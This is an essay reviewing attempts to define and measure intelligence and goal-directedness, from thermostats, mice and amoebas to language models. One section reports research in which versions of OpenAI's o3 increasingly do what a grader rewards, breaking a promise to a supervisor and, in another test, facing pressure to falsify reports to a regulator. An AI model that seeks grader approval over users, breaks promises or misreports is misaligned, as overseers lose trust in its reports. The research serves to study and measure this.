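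We could do better by choosing the code after the storm has passed, as Putnam does, so that the noon readings mean a strong opening move. But we would already need to know one. The code also doesn't determine what move the storm would have made if the opponent had moved a different pawn, so it fails Chalmers's requirement. A more elaborate code could supply a move for every position, but a chess engine would have to work out those moves, and it would play just as well without the storm.

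With a language model, the translation is trivial. Someone types the moves so far in ordinary chess notation, a lookup table converts the text into tokens, and the model's next tokens spell out something like "Nf3", meaning that a knight goes to the square f3. Neither conversion involves any knowledge of chess, so without the network nothing could choose a move. The network's adjustable numbers also determine what it would have produced after every other list of moves that fits in its input, including games nobody has played. It may play badly, or even illegally, but those are faults in its chess and don't come from our interpretation.

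The storm fails the test because of what it does with a chess position, not because it is made of air and water. If somebody could build one of Cardona and colleagues' frictionless flows and place a particle in it with perfect accuracy, they could encode a chess program and a position in the particle's starting point. The encoding would take little work, and the flow would do the rest of the computation. The flow would then have as good a claim as a laptop to be computing chess moves.

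A definition of intelligence by computation can thus exclude the weather, but only if it names a computation and forbids the interpreter to perform it. A pocket calculator passes the same test for arithmetic, so the definition must also say which computations matter. Wolpert and Korbel suggest that in many systems the value of a computation matters more than exactly which computation it is. Their example is an agent that holds some information about its surroundings, uses it to compute an action, and acts. They measure the computation's value by how much the action helps the agent, for instance by letting it extract energy from its environment. To apply that measure to a storm, we would first have to say what counts as helping it.

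## Goals: when is it informative to say that a system has one?

Most of the broad definitions depend on goals. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a storm no score until somebody assigns rewards to it, and Pezzulo and Levin's definition excludes storms because they have no preferred state. If an observer can attribute a goal to anything, these definitions exclude much less, and the objection about ants and weather becomes stronger.

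### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that saying a system has goals is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. He described several stances an observer can take to make predictions. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given certain beliefs and desires. People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance. They expect the computer to protect its queen and don't think about its circuits.

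*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches the heating on when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. Talk of goals is most useful for a game-playing computer such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo includes a neural network that can choose strong moves just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a good deal of its play. A mechanical description of a language model is also a huge list of numbers, so the same reasoning could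 justify saying that the model has goals, even if it only reacts to text.

### A goal for every behaviour

Dennett needs a test of usefulness because every system would pass a test that only required a goal to fit its behavior. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can say that this is its goal. A rock can likewise be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody who looks at it that it is a rock.

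The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers observe behaviour and try to infer the rewards that explain it. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because no action is then better than any other and whatever the system does is optimal.

Forbidding the zero reward would not help much, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They work on "as-if" agency, which concerns what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent and leaves open whether true agents need something more. They look for an imaginary environment, with a signal that marks success, in which the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents both the goal and the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system. Every system fits at least one such environment. If the system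 is deterministic, there is even one in which its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour, because the first departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. Even a rock can therefore be treated as an agent that believes its success depends on behaving exactly as it does.

An attribution of this kind does affect what the observer should attribute next. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. Its first move succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to room X. Otherwise it fails and ends up in room Y, but the agent cannot tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. The agent should choose B even though it is probably in X, because its choice matters only if it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, by accounting for what the system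 sensed and assuming it has not yet succeeded. But the observer is still free to switch to a different attribution that also fits. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank attributions or identify the systems for which the intentional stance works better than physics.

As a yes-or-no property, then, "has some goal" is empty.

### Does everything depend on the observer?

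Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency depends on choices the observer makes. They take four conditions from earlier philosophical work. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An observer must make a choice before checking any of these conditions, and Abel and colleagues call the set of choices a reference frame.

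The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the choice of boundary between a system and its surroundings with a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, programmers of a neural network that learns from rewards can count all its layers and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which behaviour is optimal. Whether something is the source of an action can also depend on how the observer describes the system. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. But a method that searches for agents in a diagram of causes and effects may find one with one choice of variables and none with another. To decide whether a goal is meaningful, the observer needs a further principle,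 such as a preference for simple goals. Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule for responding counts.

The argument from Abel and colleagues mainly shows that attributions are relative to these choices, although they call the choices arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of their frames to later work. Still, some verdicts hold in more than one frame. A thermostat stuck at 20° is not adaptive on either the looser or the stricter standard, because neither its output nor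 its rule ever changes, whereas a working thermostat is adaptive only on the looser one.

The danger is that an observer may pick the frame after seeing what the system does. If the observer fixes the boundary, the variables and the candidate goal beforehand, the attribution can turn out to be wrong. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which is also Dennett's test. Several researchers have tried to turn that test into a calculation.

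### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. The "device" hypothesis describes it by a rule that links inputs to outputs. The "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually picks the best action for reaching that goal. If the two start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the possible goals give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the average probability that the possible device rules give to it.

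They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule sets the next move according to the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle, so there are more than 10^14 possible deterministic rules. The agent hypothesis includes only four goals, one for each balloon, but allows for some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 900 times as probable. The agent hypothesis was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because very few device rules would have brought it there.

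This rules out the zero reward, which makes every action equally good and so predicts actions no better than chance. If longer descriptions start with a lower probability, the goal of doing exactly what the system does also has no advantage over the device rule, because it takes just as long to state.

The answer still depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, and on computing power. If a device description can be any program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device makes the description longer only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. The method also has no "neither" option. It gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither hypothesis predicted its path well.

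### Scoring a mouse and a thermostat

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two hypotheses with a score that measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The goal is a utility function U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that the mouse could attain. For each level they take the most random behaviour that attains it, so that the prediction assumes as little else as possible. For a single decision, these behaviours have the form

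π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the mouse observes, d is an action, E[U | d, s] is the utility the action can be expected to bring, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the predicted behaviour is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible behaviour. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

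MEG = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over what the mouse really does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms in the brackets.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p. A prediction that gives this move probability q earns p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) on average, which is largest when q = p. The score is therefore

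MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If p = 1, the last two terms are zero (counting 0 ln 0 as 0) and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If p = 0.8, they come to −0.50 and the score is 0.19. If p = 0.5, the score is zero. These figures match those of MacDermott and colleagues. Read as evidence, a score of 0.69 means that each move by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than wandering, since e^0.69 is about 2. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure picks up systematic avoidance as well as pursuit.

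In larger problems, a computer finds β by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. It works out the predicted behaviour backwards from the last decision, then compares the utility that behaviour would get with the utility the system actually gets. It raises β if the system does better than predicted and lowers β if the system does worse. With p = 0.8, the mouse gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the prediction matches that at β = ln 2. If the goal is unknown, the computer can adjust the utility function in the same way, but it may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

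Now take the thermostat that is stuck at 20°. Suppose that its owner turns the dial to 16° or 20° equally often, that the thermostat can send either command to the heating, and that the heating always obeys. The scores are:

| | Goal: room matches the dial | Goal: room is at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck thermostat | 0 | 0.69 |

The stuck thermostat matches the dial half the time, no better than chance, so it scores zero for the goal its owner cares about. But it gets a perfect score for the goal of a room at 20°. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the goal may refer to the system's own actions, which is why they see little point in scoring a language model by the text it writes. The thermostat shows that excluding actions isn't enough, because it gets a perfect score for a goal that refers only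 to the room.

We have to vary the circumstances to remove this perfect score. Suppose a window is open half the time and, when it is open, the heating needs a command of 24° to bring the room to 20°. A thermostat that could send 24° but always sends 20° now succeeds only half the time, and its score falls to zero. *Discovering Agents*, a causal account of agency by Kenton and colleagues, uses the same idea. A rock might happen to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider.

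### Black holes and kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property. Some of their objections alter the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again optimal, but it seems odd to say that the mouse has the goal of reaching the black hole.

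In both cases, neither action changes the utility, so the predicted behaviour is random at every β and the MEG score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/2) = 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed, but this is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed at all. A rock that "wants" to roll downhill also scores zero, provided that it has no alternative. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how one models the situation. If the goal were to reach the black hole as late as possible, and one direction took longer, the mouse could have a positive score.

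Their question about how finely to state a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or just an end to its hunger. We can add further conditions to each candidate, and several will predict the same run through the maze. An experimenter can separate some of them by offering cream cheese or by feeding the mouse first, but not those that predict the same behaviour in every possible test. For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone can predict where the mouse will go next from the goal "cheese" without deciding whether it wants this piece or the protein.

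The formal scores also have a serious practical limit, because the calculations become unmanageable once agents respond to one another. With two mice and one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model of a system fits it. That seems right, but whether a given model fits is still a matter of fact. They also accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

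### Do language models pursue the goals they are given?

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the ratio

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result)

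Suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and the model's towers average 16. Its score is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. For the mouse and the black hole, the score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure relative to ability might handle such cases.

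In one of the tests, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, typically off by a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of just one block. They then used its errors in 10,000 simulated games to predict how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task.

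The test, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Most of the models fell short of a full score on some tasks, and their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows that a model can have an ability and not fully use it.

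The interpretation depends on the assumptions that the small task reveals the model's full ability and that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, so a model that scores low on the goal in its instructions may be pursuing another goal quite well.

A system may also make an error because it has a mistaken picture of the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of this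 agreement could be chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good when there are few walls. Overall, the moves also fitted the real grid better than the map. Still, this suggests that counting wrong moves underestimates how consistently the model pursues the goal.

The model also sometimes moved towards objects that only looked like goals. In a grid with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

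### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users and developers want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. This is the cheese problem again, but here the difference matters because only the first kind will behave well when the grader is wrong.

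Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the users prefer, never how an AI responds, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the difference between the copies:

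gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the users want them

Before making the main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds so that a strong effect would still be visible when rates were near 0% or 100%.

An experiment can show whom a model is trying to please only if the parties' preferences conflict. Earlier trials by Højmark and colleagues could not show this because they taught models only one party's preferences. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

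A model that follows the grader should produce a positive gap, and one that follows the users should produce a negative gap. A model that just has a habit of writing comprehensions should produce no gap, like the thermostat that sends the same command whatever the dial shows. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

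They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. So the models were not just becoming more responsive to any authority they had read about.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

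| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. If we treat the two copies as one system whose input is the set of documents, MEG can put these results on the same scale as the mouse. The late version did what the grader supposedly rewarded in 87% of cases under one set and 91% under the other. The average, 89%, gives a score of about 0.35 out of a possible 0.69. The early version did so 58% of the time and scores about 0.01. The goal "do what the grader rewards" therefore predicts the late version's behaviour fairly well and the early version's hardly at all. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports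 the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

These results apply to unfinished versions of one model on particular tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The results also don't settle exactly how to state the goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. To tell these apart, researchers would need a test in which the model expects that approval will no longer protect it from modification.

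## Degrees: can a measure rescue a definition that admits everything?

A defender of the broad definition can grant that every system has some goal and performs some computation, but argue that some systems are more intelligent than others. Temperature is similar, since every object has one and differences in temperature predict how objects will behave. If intelligence works the same way, a definition that comes with a measure can cover ant colonies, storms and language models and still be informative.

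### What makes temperature informative

All bodies fit on one temperature scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that people build such scales by picking familiar reference points, such as freezing and boiling water, and then establishing which operations make sense. On the Celsius scale, differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, so water at 20° is not twice as hot as water at 10°. James Watt similarly used the horse as a reference point for power, and horsepower lets us compare a mill with a light bulb.

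Different kinds of thermometer also agree. When warmed, mercury expands and platinum's electrical resistance rises, yet thermometers based on these effects give nearly the same reading in the same bath. This is good evidence that they measure something about the bath.

Finally, temperature appears in physical laws. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whatever they are made of. Someone who knows only that the tea is at 80° and the spoon at 20° can predict that the spoon will warm up.

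A measure of intelligence would need a common scale, methods that roughly agree, and general statements that use the value to predict something other than the test result it came from. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluations often rely on ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them, which makes models hard to compare. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is more hopeful and raises the possibility that optimisation might have a unit that works in many contexts, as information turned out to have in the bit.

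### Search efficiency

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose a detailed measure for living things, based on how much more efficient a system's search for a solution is than a blind search. An earlier essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses a similar idea. It takes the probability that a random pick would do at least as well and expresses it in bits, so a result that chance would match once in 1,024 attempts counts as 10 bits.

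Chis-Ciure and Levin first describe the problem as a "problem space" with five parts, P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩:

- S is the set of states the system can be in, including the starting states and the goal states.
- O is the set of operators, or moves from one state to another, each of which has a cost.
- C is the set of constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves.
- E is an evaluation, a number for how good each state is for the system.
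- H is the horizon, or how many steps ahead the system can look.

States and operators come from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic work on how people and computers solve problems. Chis-Ciure and Levin gave the other parts equal standing because living things often modify them. Search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost to the system of reaching a goal state, and τ_blind is the average cost to a searcher that picks at random among the allowed moves. The cost can be time, energy or anything else that moves use up. A system with K = 0 does no better than chance, one with K = 1 searches ten times more cheaply, and one with K = 2 a hundred times more cheaply. If a task consists of independent stages whose cost ratios multiply, their K values add up.

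Chis-Ciure and Levin chose blind search as the null model because it doesn't make people or animals with brains the standard for everything else. They don't claim that a high K amounts to cognition in the fuller sense used by critics such as Fred Adams, who holds that cognition requires representations.

### An amoeba

Their simplest case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres (µm), about ten times its own length. Cells that wander at random spread out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the blind search time as

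τ_blind ≈ L²/D = 10,000/D

which comes to between 250 and 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, by their figures. The ratio is 150 to 200, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula, L²/2D, halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. They take this small change as a sign that K is robust, but other assumptions change K more. The formula L²/2D fits a cell in a narrow channel with a wall just behind its starting point. If the wall is instead a distance M behind the cell, the blind time becomes (L² + 2LM)/2D, by a standard random-walk calculation that they don't make. If M is 900 µm, K rises to about 3.2. If the channel has no end behind the cell, the average blind time is infinite, and so is K, even though the cell that follows the chemical does exactly the same thing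 in all these channels.

The figure of 100 seconds is also doubtful. Chis-Ciure and Levin write elsewhere in the paper that the cell pushes out a pseudopod (the bulge it crawls with) about 3 µm long about every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take about 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5.

### A flatworm

The other case is the flatworm that regrows its head in barium. In the original experiment, barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal heads that tolerated barium. The change wasn't genetic. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms lost their tolerance, and a new dose destroyed their heads within 24 hours.

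Chis-Ciure and Levin speak in one place of "a handful of genes", but the count they use is larger. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences were more or less active in the adapted heads than in ordinary ones. For the blind search, they suppose that survival requires changing just ten of these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They let 100,000 stem cells each try one combination per cell division, which takes 30 hours, so trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

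K ≈ log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, because they left out most of the worm's genes and gave the blind search 100,000 cells working in parallel. But they also assumed that only one combination works. The experiment showed which genes had changed in the adapted heads, but not how many other changes would have worked just as well. The table keeps their cell count, division time and 37 days, and varies the rest. Only the top row is their result.

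| What the blind search has to find | K |
|---|---|
| The only successful set of ten genes among 2,700 | 21 |
| The only successful set of ten genes among all 138,026 | 38 |
| The only successful set of three genes among 2,700 | 3 |
| Any successful set of ten, if one in 10⁹ works | 2.5 |
| Any successful set of ten, if one in 3 million works | 0 |

So the same worm, growing the same head in 37 days, can look vastly more efficient than the amoeba or no better than chance. We can't tell from the observations alone which row is right.

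### A stone

Chis-Ciure and Levin don't compute K for anything lifeless, but their formula allows it. Suppose a stone rolls down a slope divided into 100 steps. A blind walker starts at the top and is equally likely to go up or down at each step, except at the top, where it can only go down. It takes an average of 100² = 10,000 steps to reach the bottom. The stone takes 100, so K = log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2, which is close to the amoeba's score.

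This null model is arguably unfair, because Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind searcher to face the same constraints as the system, and gravity stops a stone from rolling uphill. If we add gravity to C, the blind walker can only go down too. It then takes 100 steps, as the stone does, and K falls to 0.

That seems the right answer for a stone, but we can do the same to the amoeba. The cell's chemistry makes it push out pseudopods towards the cyclic AMP. If we treat that chemistry as a constraint, the blind cell also heads straight for the goal, and K is again 0. The formula doesn't specify which physical regularities belong to the problem and which to the problem-solver, so somebody has to decide. Most of us would put gravity in the problem and the cell's chemistry in the solver because we already think the amoeba is solving a problem and the stone isn't.

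Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition offers a better way to separate the stone from a walker that can go uphill. It requires a system to reach its goal "despite unforeseen obstacles", which they treat as additional forbidden moves that the system discovers only when they come within its horizon. If there is a hollow halfway down the slope, the stone rolls in and stays there, so its average cost of reaching the bottom is infinite, whereas the walker eventually climbs out. With the original null model, the stone's K drops from 2 to minus infinity. *The ground of optimization* makes a related point about a ball that rolls to the centre of a valley from anywhere inside it, but not from outside.

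However, the formula omits the clause about obstacles, and the amoeba calculation doesn't include an obstacle. The flatworm calculation does include one, the barium. To apply the clause generally, an experimenter would have to choose a range of obstacles before the test and average the costs over them, and that choice would also affect K.

### Does it help to state the assumptions?

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model". In a circuit of 10,000 neurons, for example, a random walk could vary the strengths of the connections, the firing rates of the cells or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would give a different K. They see it as a virtue that anyone using K has to make such choices explicit.

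That is an advantage over just asserting that flatworms are intelligent. A critic who doubts the score of 21 can find the assumption responsible, replace it and recalculate the score. But K still isn't a common scale like temperature. Two people who disagree about the null model may both state their assumptions and still have no way to settle whether the worm or the amoeba is the better searcher.

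K is on firmer ground when two systems face the same problem, because then

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁)

and the blind cost cancels out. If one amoeba takes 100 seconds and another takes 200, their scores differ by 0.3 under any null model with a finite cost. But this comparison doesn't need a null model at all, since the two times already contain the information. The blind cost matters only when we compare systems that solve different problems, such as an amoeba and a language model, and that is where the assumptions are hardest to agree on.

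### The choice of a programming language

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, has this difficulty too, even though it covers all computable environments. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine that runs it. The choice of language matters little when measuring the complexity of long texts. Switching languages changes the result by at most a constant, because one can put a translator in front of the program.

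Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Υ, which Hutter co-invented, has no such protection. They construct an environment in which an agent gets the maximum reward forever if its first action is A, and nothing forever if it is B. If this environment's program is so short in the chosen programming language that it receives 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with A scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with B scores below 0.001, however capable they are otherwise. Such a language need not be cumbersome for other purposes. Any ordinary program could run in it with only about ten extra bits, since 2⁻¹⁰ is roughly 0.001.

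AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has to start with some action, so there is a language in which that action is wrong and AIXI scores close to zero. In another language, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter describe as unnatural the Turing machines they use for such results, and a principled way to identify a natural one would solve the problem. Markus Müller tried to find one by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some familiar language still leaves the familiar language to be chosen.

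One can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2, which gives the scale a reference point like the freezing point of water. But one fixed point doesn't determine the rest of the scale. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

K and Υ also give conflicting results. Deep Blue has a very low Υ but would have a high K at chess against a strong opponent, because random moves almost never win. A defender can fairly say that K measures skill at one problem and Υ measures general ability. But then they are different quantities, and one can't be used to check the other.

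### What would blind search be for a language model?

To compute K for a language model, we would have to define blind search for an answer. The simplest null model picks tokens at random. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and only one sequence of 20 tokens is correct. Blind search then needs about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and a model that answers correctly at once has K = 100. If the same question had a correct answer of two tokens, K would be 10, so the score would mostly reflect the length of the answer.

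Go puzzles provide a more realistic case. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, tested language models on 600 puzzles in which the player must find the move that decides whether a group of stones lives or dies. On the hardest third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when it could play anywhere, and found the right first move 19% of the time. When it could choose among four candidate moves, it was right 33% of the time. Bai and colleagues don't convert these figures into K, but a rough conversion is possible if we count each answer as one attempt, ignore the cost of thinking, and treat the puzzles as equally hard with one right move each:

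| Blind player picks from | Chance of the right move | Gemini 3.1 Pro | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 340 empty points on the board | 0.3% | 19% | 1.8 |
| 20 points near the stones in question | 5% | 19% | 0.6 |
| The four candidates | 25% | 33% | 0.1 |

The top two rows describe the same answers to the same puzzles, but K falls by two thirds if the blind player knows where on the board to look.

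Bai and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a program that plays out many possible continuations but hasn't learned which moves are promising. With 200 trials per puzzle, it solved 1% of the hardest puzzles when it could play anywhere. KataGo, a Go program in which a neural network guides the search, solved 42% with the same number of trials. These results place the language model between unguided and expert search, which is informative about Go. But Bai and colleagues warn that a trial is not equivalent to any number of tokens, so there is no common unit of search effort to put into the formula for K. The scores are also out of date, because Google has since released a newer Gemini.

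They do report a score called Search Efficiency, which differs from K. It runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how much of a model's written reasoning goes into wrong moves and how early the right one appears. The model Kimi K2.5 solved more of the hardest puzzles than the unguided program (4.4% against 1%) but had a lower Search Efficiency (10.4 against 13.4). So two reasonable measures of search can rank the same pair of systems differently, even within one test.

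Other researchers have replaced blind search with something else:

- *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares the number with how many people need. This penalises trying everything, but gives up the neutrality that Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted, because people become the standard.
- *Intelligence Test* (2025) has no baseline and just counts failed attempts before success. A stone that always reaches the bottom of the slope never fails, so it would get a perfect score.
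- Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure how many bits someone needs to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or a protein sequence, with the help of an AI system. They compare versions of the system with and without components such as tools, under the same task and computing budget.

Qin and Zhang's approach holds the problem fixed, as does the comparison of two amoebas. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) likewise compares the work needed to produce a result with and without a given prompt. It rejects one way of estimating that work because success may depend on lines of thought so rare that researchers would need exponentially many samples to find them. The same difficulty affects K, since nobody can observe a blind search that succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The work such a search requires has to be calculated from assumptions.

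### A score for GPT-5

Nobody appears to have published a value of K itself for a language model. The nearest attempt is by Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, who measures how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid but would be rare without it. If p₀ is the probability of such an outcome under a passive baseline and p is its probability with the system, the score on a logarithmic scale is

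L = log₁₀(p / p₀)

This equals K when a search consists of independent attempts that all use the same resources, because blind search then needs 1/p₀ attempts on average and the system needs 1/p. Passive matter scores 0 by definition, since its ordinary behaviour is the baseline. A stone rolling downhill therefore scores 0, which is intuitively correct, but only because Chattopadhyay included gravity in the null model.

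For text, Chattopadhyay starts from an estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. The target is sentences of high literary or intellectual quality, which Chattopadhyay puts at 10⁷ (2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each). A random pick from all interpretable sentences would hit the target with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Chattopadhyay assumes that an expert human writer hits it every time, which gives L = 14.7.

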